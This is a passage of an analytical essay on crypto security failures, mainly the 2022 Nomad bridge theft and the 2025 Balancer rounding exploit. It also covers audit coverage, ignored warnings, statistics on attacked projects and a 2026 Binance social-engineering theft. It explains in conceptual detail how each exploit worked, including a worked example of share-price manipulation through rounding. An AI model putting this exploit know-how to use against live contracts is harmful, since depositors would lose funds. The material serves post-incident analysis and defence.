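A contract on Ethereum cannot read data on another blockchain, so tokens cannot simply move from one to the other. A bridge instead locks tokens on one blockchain and issues claims on them on the other. When a user sends 100 coins to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, that contract keeps them, and a second contract on the other blockchain creates 100 "wrapped" tokens. gmhacker.eth, in *Hack Analysis*, compares these to IOUs. Whoever holds the wrapped tokens can later destroy them to release the original coins on Ethereum.

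The coins stay locked for as long as anyone uses the wrapped version, so users' deposits accumulate in one contract. That contract releases coins when it receives a message from the other blockchain, so a thief who can forge such a message can take other people's deposits. Everyone who holds wrapped tokens then loses too, because the tokens are no longer backed by anything.

Nomad opened its bridge in January 2022. Unique Tokens' *Cross-Chain Bridge Nomad Loses $190 Million* (2022) reports that Nomad raised about $22.4 million from investors led by Polychain Capital. According to a later *Complaint* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the company advertised Nomad as "security-first", and its social media account quoted its chief executive as saying, "We're secure... period". The company settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, so no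 court tested them.

Nomad based its safety claims on "watchers". An operator regularly posted a signed summary of new messages to the receiving blockchain, and the summary took effect only after a waiting period in which any watcher could show that it was fraudulent. One honest watcher was supposed to be enough to protect everyone. Nomad claimed less in its technical writing. *Nomad Bridge Hack*, by Scallop, a company designing its own bridge, quotes an essay in which Nomad conceded that it would "not be provably secure" but was designed to be "secure in practice". Watchers could stop a false summary, but they could not stop the contract from paying out without checking the summary.

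### An empty value that counted as proof

Nomad's receiving contract, called Replica, handled each message in two steps:

1. Anyone could call a function named "prove" with the message's hash, a 256-bit number that serves as its fingerprint, and evidence that the message was in the summary. If the evidence was good, the contract made a note beside the hash.
2. A function named "process" looked up the note and, if it was in order, carried out the message, for example by paying out coins.

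The summary was the root of a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a long list into a single number.

BlockSec's *How Unchecked Mapping Makes $200,000,000 Losses of Nomad Bridge* (2022) compares the contract before and after the June change. In the old version, the note was a fixed mark meaning "proven", and "process" rejected any message without it. In the new version, the note was the root the message belonged to, and "process" checked whether that root was confirmed.

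The new check mishandled unproven messages. In Solidity, looking up an entry that was never written returns zero. The old check rejected an unproven message because zero was not the mark for "proven". The new check treated zero as a root and looked up the time from which that root was valid.

When Nomad's developers set up the contract, they gave zero as the starting root, and the set-up function approved that root in advance by recording its time as 1. The contract counted time in seconds from the start of 1970, so the zero root appeared to have been valid for more than fifty years, and every unproved message passed.

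Neither the approval nor the new check was dangerous without the other:

| | Old check: is there a "proven" mark? | New check: is the root confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero not approved as a root | Refuses unproved messages | Refuses unproved messages |
| Zero approved as a root | Refuses unproved messages | Accepts any unproved message |

gmhacker.eth dates the approval of zero to a routine upgrade on 21 April 2022, and the FTC dates the new code to 21 June. For the two months in between, the approval did no harm. Lerner had warned after The DAO that harmless code can become dangerous when the code around it changes, and Nomad is a clear example.

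BlockSec found that the Nomad bridge's code accepted zero as trusted both before and after the upgrade, but that the old version was safe. The upgrade's new check was therefore as much a cause of the failure as the trusted zero. Many accounts blame only the zero, and Stephens argues in *Bridge Misconfiguration Vulnerabilities* that the checking code had no bug.

### A theft anyone could copy

The first big theft took 100 wrapped bitcoins, worth about $2.3 million. The thief only had to send a correctly formatted message telling the bridge to pay a particular address. Since the transaction was public, others could copy the message, put in their own address and send it again. The altered message had a new hash, so the contract treated it as one it had not yet processed. The security researcher samczsun pointed out that people did not need to know Solidity to join in (ITPro's *Nomad crypto bridge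 drained of $190 million through “chaotic” exploit*).

The bridge was almost empty within hours. The FTC values the loss at $186 million. The eight tokens listed in CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* add up to about $188 million, nearly half of it in the dollar-pegged token USDC.

The first theft left almost 99% of the money in the bridge, so a quick way to switch the bridge off could have saved most of it. That much money remained partly by luck. gmhacker.eth later wrote an 87-line attack that emptied a private copy of the bridge in one transaction, too fast for any human to stop.

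In its analysis of 2 August, BlockSec reported that the contract had processed an unproved message about two days earlier. It is unclear whether the sender was rehearsing a theft, but an automatic alarm for messages processed without proof would have gone off before the money was stolen.

### The finding was not the flaw

Quantstamp, a security firm, audited Nomad in June 2022, about five months after the bridge opened. Nomad announced the audit as the "first official Audit" of its protocol.

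After the theft, people focused on QSP-19, a finding in Quantstamp's report that Scallop presents as the vulnerability the thieves used. In the usual account, the auditors said someone might be able to prove an empty entry in the message tree and rated the risk low. Nomad's developers replied that this was practically impossible, and the auditors answered that the developers had misunderstood.

If that is what the finding concerned, it was about a different zero. An empty entry has a zero where a message's hash should be, so proving it would record a proof for the hash zero. To steal anything this way, a thief would also need a real message whose hash was zero, and the chance that any given message hashes to zero is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If the developers meant this, they were right that nobody could profit, but the auditors could still have been right that proving the empty entry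 was easy.

The August thieves exploited a zero in place of a root and never called "prove", so the thefts would have worked even if Nomad had accepted the finding and made "prove" refuse empty entries. Quantstamp also maintains that Nomad wrote the faulty check after the audit had begun. If so, the auditors could not have been describing it.

Stephens, who runs a security firm, is harsher. He writes that reviewers had raised the risk of treating zero as a trusted value, and that developers easily dismiss such findings by saying they would never use that value. He does not name the finding, and QSP-19 as usually described doesn't fit his account.

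Still, the finding was close enough to the flaw to have been useful. The auditors had noticed that the contract might mishandle an empty value in one place. The developers could have looked for other places where it might read one, and looked again after rewriting the check. Tual made a similar mistake with The DAO's dividend function when he showed that one route to the money was closed and did not look for others.

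Auditors have trouble winning disputes like this because the developers decide what to change. Crosschain Risk Framework's *Code Auditing* notes that teams sometimes acknowledge a finding but do not fix it because an attack seems difficult or the change would be awkward. It advises users to read the unresolved findings in an audit report, but a careful reader of QSP-19 could have correctly concluded that it did not endanger the money.

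Testing would have been more useful than arguing, because sending an unproved message to a private copy of the live contract after 21 June would have revealed the flaw at once. The test needed a copy of the live contract because a test contract set up with a different starting root would have refused the message. Odysseus, a member of Nomad's team, recommends such tests in *Nomad* (2022), a thread of his own lessons from the theft, because bugs often appear only with the data on the blockchain.

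### Who had read the new code

In *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, Tong compared the deployed contract with the version Quantstamp had audited. Only 18.6% of the code in Replica's file matched, and "prove", "process" and the function that checked roots had changed substantially. Tong's firm competes with Quantstamp and was promoting a tool for such comparisons, but BlockSec's comparison of the two versions also shows changes to all three functions.

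If an audit finds 80% of the serious flaws in the code it covers, but only 18.6% of the deployed file was audited, it will have found about 15% of the file's serious flaws, assuming flaws are spread evenly. The true figure may well be lower, since new code has had less time in use.

According to the Crosschain Risk Framework, Nomad's developers believed that the auditors had also checked the changes made in response to the audit's findings, but the report covered only the code before those changes. A team that knows its code is unaudited can take other precautions. Like Parity's corrected library, Nomad's new code was a repair that nobody had reviewed as carefully as the original.

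I think a second audit would have had a fair chance of finding the flaw, but Nomad never commissioned one. The set-up function approved whatever starting root it received, and a careful auditor could have asked what would happen if that root was zero. CertiK, another audit firm, argues that auditors would have struggled to find the flaw because they usually assume that a contract's settings are correct. An auditor who read only the new check would have had to know, or ask, whether zero was an approved root.

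### What the company knew

The FTC's evidence suggests that Nomad's leaders were less confident in private than in public. When a fault in the bridge's website cost a user money, they decided against a refund. The chief executive wrote that the company offered a free interface to a protocol that "may have bugs / issues", and the chief operating officer agreed because "there are no guarantees of safety". Given these remarks, "We're secure... period" seems more like advertising than what they believed.

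Their conduct is harder to explain as advertising. Months before the theft, an engineer told the chief executive that a serious earlier flaw had reached the live system because of inadequate testing. A potential business partner warned that upgrades were risky. A senior engineer proposed "circuit breakers" to stop the bridge in an emergency, and Nomad itself wrote on a marketing page that it was absurd to let $100 million leave in one transaction without them. Nomad still had none, and its tests mostly checked that valid messages went through. The leaders seem to have accepted that the code had bugs but assumed that nobody would find a disastrous one before they had time to make improvements. The FTC chose this evidence to support its case, though, and other messages might show more care.

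Besides the audit, Nomad opened a bug bounty on 9 June 2022, less than two weeks before it changed the code. Immunefi's *Nomad*, a 2024 copy of the terms, sets the reward for a critical flaw at 10% of the money at risk, up to $100,000. Without the cap, a report of the flaw exploited in August 2022 would have earned about $18.6 million. If the cap was the same in 2022, the first thief took 23 times the maximum reward in a single transaction.

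On the day of the theft, a social media user alerted the company, and its lead engineers at first debated whether the screenshots were fake. An engineer on a plane had to send pieces of code by chat to the manager on duty. By the time they shut the bridge down, it was empty. Odysseus advises other developers to rehearse emergencies, because a team that has never simulated one will not react in time.

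### Recovery and legal action

Some of the people who copied the theft did so to protect the money and gave it back. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, roughly a fifth of the loss, and the FTC puts users' remaining losses at more than $100 million.

The FTC announced its settlement with Illusory Systems, the company behind Nomad, in December 2025, subject to public comment and final approval. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* would require the company to return the recovered money and forbid it from misrepresenting its security. If the company operates a bridge, it would also need a security programme with outside assessments for ten years and a quick way to pause any system that makes irreversible transfers, unless it swears that such a pause is technically infeasible. The order would not require the company to reimburse users for money it had not recovered.

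Israeli police arrested Alexander Gurevich, a Russian-Israeli citizen, on 1 May 2025 as he tried to board a flight to Russia. *Alleged Nomad Bridge Hacker Arrested and Faces US Extradition* (Dissent, 2025) relays the accusation that he was the first to exploit the flaw and took about $2.89 million. TRM Labs' *Key Suspect in $190M Nomad Bridge Exploit Extradited to the United States* reports that Israel approved his extradition. Even if convicted, he would be responsible for only about 1.5% of the money taken.

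## Balancer, 2025: eleven audits and years without a theft

Balancer, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, is much harder to call careless than Nomad, whose developers put code into service that no outside auditor had read. Balancer launched in 2020, and four security firms wrote eleven audit reports on its second version between 2021 and 2023. It also offered up to 1,000 ether, worth about $3.7 million in late 2025, to anyone who reported a critical flaw. On 3 November 2025 a thief exploited a rounding error that had been in the code for more than four years and took roughly $100 million.

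On the day of the theft, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported an estimate of about $128 million. Totals this large include losses at other exchanges that had copied Balancer's code. *Balancer*, published by Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, traced $111 million, of which about $94 million came from Balancer itself and nearly $18 million from three copies. Balancer's true loss is somewhat higher, because Rekt counted only $390,000 on the Polygon blockchain, where one rescuer alone later returned $2.7 million.

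### How a rounding error emptied the pools

Balancer's customers trade against a pool of two or more tokens that other people have deposited. Depositors receive shares that they can redeem later. The thief stole from Composable Stable Pools, which held tokens whose values move together, such as ether and a token representing interest-earning ether.

To work out a price, a pool first converted its tokens to a common measure. Contracts calculate in whole numbers, so the conversion dropped any fraction. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of OpenZeppelin, describe a trade in which the thief asked to take out 17 units of a token with a conversion rate of 1.058. The units were worth 17.98, but the contract priced them as 17, so the pool lost 0.98 of a unit, or about 5% of the value of the trade. On a trade of 17 million units, dropping the fraction would have cost the pool less than one unit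 in almost 18 million.

One ether contains 10¹⁸ units, so the error was worth less than a trillionth of a cent. Programmers normally round in the pool's favour, and Balancer's developers did so elsewhere. When a customer names the amount to take out, the pool should round that amount up, but the conversion function rounded down in every trade. The developers knew this and wrote in a comment beside the code that they expected the impact to be "minimal", which was true of ordinary trades.

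The thief used two of Balancer's features to make it matter. Customers could trade a pool's own shares inside the pool, like any other token. They could also combine many trades in one transaction and settle only at the end, so they could spend shares they did not own if they bought them back before the transaction finished.

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that a pool holds 1,000,000 coins against 1,000,000 shares, so each share is worth one coin, and that each badly rounded trade costs the pool one coin.

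1. The thief borrows 999,900 shares and trades them for 999,900 coins. The pool now has 100 coins against 100 remaining shares.
2. The thief makes 50 tiny trades and gains one coin on each. Now 50 coins back 100 shares, so a share is worth half a coin.
3. The thief buys back 999,900 shares at half a coin each, pays 499,950 coins, and settles the debt.

The thief has received 999,950 coins and paid 499,950, for a profit of 500,000. Only 50 of those coins came from rounding. The rest came from halving the share price before repaying a debt in shares. In a full pool, the same 50 trades would have lowered the share price by 0.005%.

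Real pools used a more complicated formula, but Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) describes the same sequence. Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained 128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* reports more than 65 tiny trades in the attack. Brener and colleagues found that these came in groups of three. The first trade adjusted the balances so that rounding would do the most damage, the second exploited the error, and the third restored the balances for the next round.

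### What the eleven audits covered

Balancer publishes a list of its audits and warns that they do not guarantee correctness and that Balancer changed some contracts afterwards. Only two of the eleven reports name the Composable Stable Pool, and a third covers its predecessor.

| Audit report | Pool type that the thief robbed | What the auditors did about rounding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, March 2021 | Did not exist yet | Read the conversion function while its results were still exact |
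| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | Did not exist yet | Found other rounding errors and wrote a guide to avoiding them |
| OpenZeppelin, October 2021 | Outside the scope | Reviewed changes to an older pool type |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Covered its predecessor | Reported a rounding problem of "undetermined severity" |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | Covered | Left out the mathematical library |
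| Certora, September 2022 | Covered | Proved rules that did not concern rounding |
| Five others, 2021 to 2023 | Outside the scope | Reviewed other parts of Balancer |

When OpenZeppelin's auditors read the conversion function in early 2021, it adjusted only for the number of decimal places in each token. It did this by multiplying whole numbers by powers of ten, which leaves no fraction to round off. The developers wrote in a comment that there was no rounding error "unless" someone replaced the function that supplied the conversion rates. In July 2021 they replaced it for one type of pool, so that the rates also reflected how much each token was worth. On 20 September they did the same for the pool type that became the Composable Stable Pool. The old rounding and the new rates were harmful only in combination, like the two changes that opened Nomad's bridge to theft.

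Trail of Bits came closest to catching the flaw. In October 2021 its auditors reported a rounding problem in Linear Pools, a related type of pool, but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there, so they rated its severity "undetermined". They recommended fuzzing, in which a program runs code on huge numbers of random inputs, to check the rounding direction of every calculation. Trail of Bits says in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that the thief used the same vulnerability. "Undetermined" does not mean "low", but a team working through a list of findings will naturally start with the dangers that the auditors are sure of. Fuzzing might not have settled the matter, since Trail of Bits concedes that an error of one unit may look insignificant when a fuzzer first finds it.

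Trail of Bits reviewed the Composable Stable Pool in 2022, but the agreed scope excluded the library that contained the pricing formula. This only partly explains why the review missed the error, because Brener and colleagues place it in the conversion step, which runs before the formula.

Certora spent three months in 2022 formally verifying the same pool. Its *Stable Pool* (2022) reports that the code was correct "with respect to the formal rules" that the Certora and Balancer teams had written. Certora later singled out the rules that customers' shares never add up to more than the total supply and that nobody can create shares without adding assets. Neither rule limits how cheaply a customer can trade. Certora had also simplified the pricing formula to make the proofs manageable, and such simplification can hide small rounding errors. It now says it would have exposed the flaw with a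 rule that a customer who swaps one token for another and back must never end up with more. The prover covers every possible value, including tiny balances that human testers were unlikely to choose.

All three firms wrote these accounts with their reputations at stake, and each stresses what it had not agreed to check, but the dates and scopes they give match Balancer's own list. Trail of Bits also says that in 2021 the industry did not consider rounding a significant risk. OpenZeppelin's earlier *Balancer Contracts Audit*, a review of the exchange's first version, supports this. It noted that rounding errors did not always favour the pool, and rated the problem as low severity.

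### The warning of August 2023

On 11 August 2023 a hacker called GothicShanon89238 reported a rounding error in Balancer's Linear Pools. *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review*, published by Immunefi, which ran the bug bounty, describes an attack almost identical to the later theft. The attacker would borrow shares to drain a pool almost to zero, make many tiny trades in which the pool rounded the wrong way, and buy back the shares at a reduced price. About $242 million was at risk. In 2021 Trail of Bits had been unable to tell whether anyone could exploit the rounding in Linear Pools.

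Balancer paid a $1 million reward and urged customers to withdraw, which cut the sum at risk to $40 million. Thieves still took about $2.1 million in the days after the warning, according to BlockSec. They had therefore already exploited rounding in Balancer's second version two years before the large theft.

Balancer's developers were frank about their mistakes in a post-mortem, which *Bera Bex Security Review* (0xIcingdeath, Xiaoming90 and J4X, 2024) quotes at length. They wrote that high confidence was understandable after nearly a year of work and three full audits, but that they "went full Elton John on the rose-colored glasses". They had given themselves the power to pause each pool only for the first three months after its launch. In hindsight this seemed "hopelessly naive", because they found the first flaw in the central contract two years after that contract launched. By August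 2023 they could no longer pause the Linear Pools, and could protect most of them only because the tokens inside happened to be upgradeable.

The developers responded by extending the pause period to four years in version 6 of the Composable Stable Pool and designing a third version of the whole exchange, in which every calculation has an explicit rounding direction. But customers' money stayed in version 5 pools, whose code nobody could change. Balancer had been able to pause those pools in August 2023 because they were still new, but by November 2025 it no longer could.

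### Unreasonable or unlucky?

Only three of the eleven audits covered this pool type or its predecessor, so most of them had little chance of finding the flaw. The years without a large theft were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. A clean record proves little about rare events, and Trail of Bits says that thefts through rounding became widespread only from 2023, when one emptied a lending service called Hundred Finance. The years before that mainly showed that the code could resist other kinds of attack.

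Well-informed experts also missed the flaw. In autumn 2024, 0xIcingdeath and colleagues spent almost four weeks reviewing BEX, a copy of Balancer on a blockchain called Berachain. They listed eight earlier problems in Balancer's code and attributed two of them, both affecting Composable Stable Pools, to rounding. Yet they reported ten issues in BEX, none rated above low risk, and did not mention the rounding in the conversion step. Most of their findings concern settings and Berachain's own additions, so they may have spent little time on the arithmetic.

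Experts could find the flaw once they knew there was something to find. Certora's engineers noticed the attack at 08:15 UTC on 3 November and had identified the cause by 10:30. They had the thief's transactions to work from, which made the search much easier. GothicShanon89238 had given Balancer's developers a weaker clue in 2023 by describing the sequence of trades to look for in the other pools.

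Until August 2023 Balancer's confidence was mostly reasonable. Its developers had paid for far more checking than most, and the one relevant finding was reported without a judgment of how dangerous it was. After that month they had good reason to doubt every rounding decision in the pools that allowed the same sequence. The comment beside the conversion function identified one such decision and the condition that made it unsafe. Yet Balancer lists no audit of any version 2 pool after October 2022. If a review of the arithmetic in the old pools had cost $200,000, it would have been worth buying for anything better than a 1 in 470 chance of preventing the $94 million theft.

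Balancer may have had reviews that its list does not include. Even if the developers had found the flaw, they could not have repaired the version 5 pools and could only have asked depositors to leave, as they did in 2023. Still, they gave new pools a longer pause period, which shows that they expected more flaws to surface late. For the old pools, they relied on the track record.

### Copied code, copied flaw

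The attack began at about 07:46 UTC. An automatic alarm system paused the version 6 pools within roughly 20 minutes, sparing them most of the damage. According to Balancer's preliminary post-mortem, as reported by ForkLog, the main losses were in the version 5 pools, whose pause period had expired.

Other thieves began copying the attack 53 minutes later. The first thief had put a helper contract on the blockchain to do the arithmetic, and anyone could read its source code. Rekt counted 27 copies of Balancer's second version with the same flaw, and imitators were still attacking a week later.

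The operators of these copies had also relied on Balancer's reputation for safety. Beethoven X's *Security* stated that the exchange used Balancer's contracts "verbatim" and that these had passed several full audits. *Audits*, from another copy, BurrBear, lists the reports on Balancer's code as assurance for its own. An exact copy deserves as much confidence as the original, but no more. If the auditors of the original never checked the rounding, every copy has the same gap, and a customer who spreads money across several copies can lose all of it to one flaw.

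The thefts spread to Beethoven X on Optimism, which lost about $1.3 million; Beets on Sonic, which lost $3.4 million; and BEX on Berachain, which lost $12.9 million. Berachain's operators stopped their entire blockchain and changed its rules to reverse the damage, and a friendly hacker who held the money returned it. Sonic's developers froze the thief's accounts. Both groups used powers that most blockchain operators promise not to use.

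### Repayment and retreat

BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) put the total loss at over $125 million, copies included, and the amount recovered at about $45 million. StakeWise, which issues two of the stolen tokens, used its control over them to take back about $19.7 million worth. Friendly hackers rescued another $3.9 million from Balancer's pools. Balancer and Certora also emptied some older pools with the same flaw before any thief reached them, securing $4.1 million.

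In *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, Xeonus and 0xDanko proposed returning rescued money only to depositors in the pool it came from. A depositor's recovery therefore depended on whether a rescuer had reached that pool. Customers who asked about two of the robbed pools were told that nobody had recovered anything from either. Depositors would have to release Balancer from liability to claim their share. One objected that Balancer was holding the assets "hostage" and should simply send them back.

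Depositors also left. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Balancer Labs shuts down after $110 million hack* reports that the money held in Balancer fell from around $775 million to $300 million after the theft, and to about $150 million by spring 2026. In March 2026 the co-founder Fernando Martinelli announced in *On the Future of Balancer* that Balancer Labs, the company that had built the exchange, would close. The company had no revenue of its own, and the theft had exposed it to legal claims. The exchange would continue with a smaller team, lower costs and a new fee structure.

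Martinelli wrote, "What failed was not the technology," and blamed the project's economics and the "accumulated weight of security incidents". Those incidents were failures of the technology, although the attack did not harm the newer third version.

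## What the cases share and where they differ

The six failures happened to very different teams. Balancer's developers had eleven audit reports and more than two years to act on their most relevant warning, whereas Slock.it had a three-page report and five days. The table shows what people relied on in each case and what went wrong.

| Case | Money involved | Ground for confidence | Warning | Time from warning to failure | Kind of error | Loss |
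|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | $840 million committed | A simpler site in 2010, faith in quick repairs | 18 formal warnings, then a bad load test | Over 2 years for the earliest, 5 days for the load test | Overload and hundreds of software errors | Six enrolments on day one, two months of poor service |
| The DAO, 2016 | $150 million held | Expert authors, a five-day audit, public code | The same mistake in its dividend function | 5 days | Paid before updating the balance | About $53 million stolen, later reversed |
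| Parity, 2017 | $154 million held | The maker's reputation, an audit of an earlier design | A comment that anyone could initialise the library | 2 to 3 months | Shared library left without an owner | $154 million frozen |
| EOS, 2018 | $4.1 billion raised | The founders' record, other buyers | Outsiders' reports of other serious flaws | 19 days | Fault in handling delayed transactions | A stoppage of 4 to 5 hours |
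| Nomad, 2022 | $190 million held | An audit, "watchers" | An audit finding about a different flaw | At least 6 weeks | New check accepted a zero that the set-up had approved | $186 million stolen, a fifth recovered |
| Balancer, 2025 | $775 million held | Eleven audits, years without a large theft | A nearly identical attack on related pools | Almost 27 months | Rounding in the customer's favour | About $94 million stolen, copies excluded |

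The EOS figure is what buyers paid, and the HealthCare.gov figure is what the government had committed by March 2014. The other four figures are the amounts the contracts held. The Parity row covers the November freeze, not the July theft.

### What recurs

In three cases developers had a relevant warning and misjudged what it was about. Slock.it treated the recursive call bug as a fault in an empty dividend account. Parity treated its ownerless library as a matter of convenience. Balancer's developers took the 2023 report seriously, but they mostly applied it to the pools it named and to future code, while money stayed in older pools with the same kind of rounding. Slock.it and Balancer both needed to check the rest of their code for the same mistake.

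Nomad fits the pattern of overconfidence less well, because its developers may have answered the auditors correctly about a different zero value from the one attackers later exploited. Block.one fixed the flaws that outsiders reported, but a fault nobody had reported then stopped the network. At HealthCare.gov, the technicians understood the warnings, but their superiors never saw all of them together.

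A more common mistake was to treat evidence about one thing as evidence about another. Parity, Nomad and Balancer all relied partly on audits of code that they later changed. CMS staff drew confidence from a website that only displayed information, and EOS buyers drew confidence from Daniel Larimer's earlier projects. The evidence was usually genuine, but someone who checked what it covered could have seen how little it applied.

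Some projects also spent little on review compared with the money at stake. The DAO's investors balked at paying for more than one security expert, and Nomad's largest reward for reporting a flaw was probably a tiny fraction of the money in its bridge. But a large budget helps only if it is spent on the part that will fail. Balancer failed despite paying for far more checking than most projects, and CMS spent hundreds of millions of dollars without ever completing an end-to-end test.

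The thefts from Nomad and Balancer, like the earlier failures of The DAO and Parity, each depended on two features that looked harmless separately. The DAO combined a payment of zero with a balance it updated late, and Parity combined an unclaimed library with a "kill" function from an older design. A reviewer who looked at only one of the two features could reasonably have approved it.

Better judgement at the last moment would not always have saved the money. By 12 June 2016, The DAO's investors no longer had time to leave or move the fund to new code before the theft, so a franker statement from Stephan Tual would probably have changed little. Their costly misjudgement came earlier, when they declined further checks. Parity, by contrast, could have closed the gap with one transaction on any day for at least two months, and Balancer had time to ask depositors to leave its old pools.

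### The missing survivors

All six cases are failures, so they cannot show whether these mistakes make failure more likely. Perhaps most successful teams also run unaudited code, misjudge warnings and spend little on review, but no thief has noticed the flaws. Finding out would require comparing these cases with projects that survived.

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) made such a comparison for audits. Their survey of attacks on decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts), *SoK*, matched 776 projects on two blockchains with records of attacks up to April 2022.

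| | Attacked | Not attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 23 | 540 | 4.1% |
| Not audited | 33 | 180 | 15.5% |

Audited projects suffered attacks about a quarter as often as the others. Of the 56 victims, 41% had an audit, compared with 75% of the survivors. Someone who studied only the victims would miss this difference and might conclude that audits do little good.

Zhou and colleagues call this a rough approximation because they had so few victims. Careful teams may both buy audits and write better code, which would make audits look more effective than they are. But the lists of audits date from June 2022, so a project that hired auditors only after an attack may have counted as audited, which would make audits look less effective. When the researchers compared victims with one another, they found no strong evidence that audits and emergency pause switches reduced the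 harm. Audits may therefore prevent some attacks without reducing the harm from the rest.

A more recent count covers only victims but gives causes. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, classified 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, totaling $7.76 billion. Of the victims, 105 (48%) had at least one public audit. Beyer attributes nine of the twelve largest losses in this group to causes outside the normal scope of an audit, such as stolen keys. In the other three, including Nomad, the vulnerable code had changed since the audit, lay outside its scope, or was on a path that the reviewers had not fully explored. This is good evidence that people rely on audits that don't cover what later fails, because Beyer counted every theft that met fixed criteria.

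Beyer works for an audit firm, which gives him a reason to prefer this explanation. His list also omits Balancer, whose loss was large enough to be included, so 48% may be too low.

The mistakes in the four contracts were all of common kinds. Beyer also collected 23,818 findings from published audit reports, of which 491 concern reentrancy, 562 rounding and precision, and 1,749 initialisation or upgrades. Parity's ownerless library and Nomad's trusted zero belong to the last category, whose share of the findings rose from about 4% in 2022 to 11% in 2025. Beyer connects this rise with the spread of upgradeable contracts. Most thefts are much smaller than the ones in the table, and the twenty largest of the 218 account for 71% of the money.

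Automatic tools would have stopped few of these attacks. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2023) ran five popular tools on the contracts involved in 127 real attacks that had cost $2.3 billion. The tools could have prevented 11 attacks, which caused $149 million in losses, and all 11 involved reentrancy, the flaw in The DAO. Another 95 attacks used kinds of flaws that none of the tools looks for. Tools that need a person to first write down what the contract should do might have prevented 47. These results cover tools available to developers in Nomad's time, and tools have had three years to improve since.

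### Warnings that came to nothing

Nobody seems to have counted the projects that received a specific warning from a person, ignored it and survived. The nearest evidence concerns warnings from software. Perez and Livshits (2019), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, followed 23,327 contracts that six academic projects had reported as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited only 1.98% of the contracts and taken at most 0.27% of the 3 million ether held in them. Perez and Livshits explain that most of the 3 million ether was in a few contracts that nobody could exploit in practice.

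Many of the warnings were false alarms. *Why smart contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploited* examined 4,364 contracts flagged by software and found 75% of them unexploitable. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) reported working exploits for only 91 of 143 contracts that researchers had already labelled as vulnerable. In an experiment described in *DAppSCAN* (2023), nine tools together flagged 97% of 47,518 contracts, so a developer could learn almost nothing from one of those warnings.

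Outside blockchains, too, attackers are known to have used only a small share of published software flaws. According to *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), the US government's catalogue of such flaws had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, less than 0.75% of all published flaws.

A developer who ignores a warning will usually suffer no loss, and may take each such outcome as proof of good judgement. Ignoring the warning can still be a bad decision. If a contract holds $150 million and a warning implies even a 0.27% chance of losing it all, the expected loss is $405,000, which would pay for a lot of checking. The percentage is only illustrative, because it comes from software alarms about a mixture of contracts. The warnings to Slock.it and Balancer were much stronger. Maker's developers had carried out the attack on their own contract, and the hacker who wrote to Balancer described a workable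 theft with $242 million at risk.

Warnings that people act on get little attention afterwards. Balancer lost only about $2.1 million after the 2023 report, and that episode would now look like a success for bug bounties if nobody had robbed Balancer two years later.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning an outcome that it was easier to foresee than it was, also changes how the warnings look. Case studies are especially prone to it, because a writer who knows which line of code failed will search old documents for anything resembling it. For example, readers who knew that the thieves had used a zero took QSP-19, a finding about a zero in Nomad's audit, for a prediction. In June 2022 it was one low-risk item in a list, and about 60% of the findings in Beyer's collection are low-risk or informational.

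It is fairer to judge developers by what a sensible person would do with every warning of that strength, most of which are not followed by a failure. By that standard, Nomad's developers did reasonably well on QSP-19, though not on their testing, and so did Balancer's before August 2023. Parity did badly, because a thief had used the same function a few weeks earlier and the remedy would have taken almost no effort. Slock.it also did badly, because it had a confirmed bug of a known and dangerous type in its own code. HealthCare.gov is the easiest to judge, because its technicians put their doubts in emails before the launch.

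### Thefts that need no flaw in the code

A team could be right about its code and still lose its funds. Beyer attributes 49.6% of the losses in his set to stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and takeovers of projects' voting systems.

In late 2026 the proportion was far higher. On 29 October thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about four-fifths as much as all 218 of Beyer's thefts together. According to the company's account, summarised in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the attackers contacted an engineer with a fake job offer and, at the second interview, set an assignment that contained malicious code. From the engineer's computer they reached two others, and they used stolen employee credentials to get into the internal service that signs Binance's payments and have it sign theirs. *How the Biggest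 Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that another exchange, Bitget, had lost $387 million in the same way in September.

Binance said it lost valuable time working out how to revoke access while the attack was under way. Nomad's engineers had the same trouble in 2022, when one of them was sending code by chat from a plane.

Flaws in contracts cost very little by comparison. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, recorded three thefts that exploited such flaws between 22 and 28 October, worth about $1.9 million together. According to CertiK figures reported in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026), 11 wallet compromises accounted for 77% of that month's losses and 34 exploits for 8%. Without a $133 million wallet attack on a French bank, wallet compromises would still account for about 55% of the total and exploits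 about 16%.

One month of low losses from contract exploits does not prove that contract code has become safe, since a single theft as large as Nomad's would push losses back up. But even unbreakable code gives little protection if a stranger can get the owner's systems to order a payment.

### Security mindset

A popular explanation for failures like the four contract cases is that the developers lacked what the security expert Bruce Schneier calls a "security mindset". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed the idea in 2017 in two fictional dialogues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Coral, a security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is much harder to write than software that merely works.

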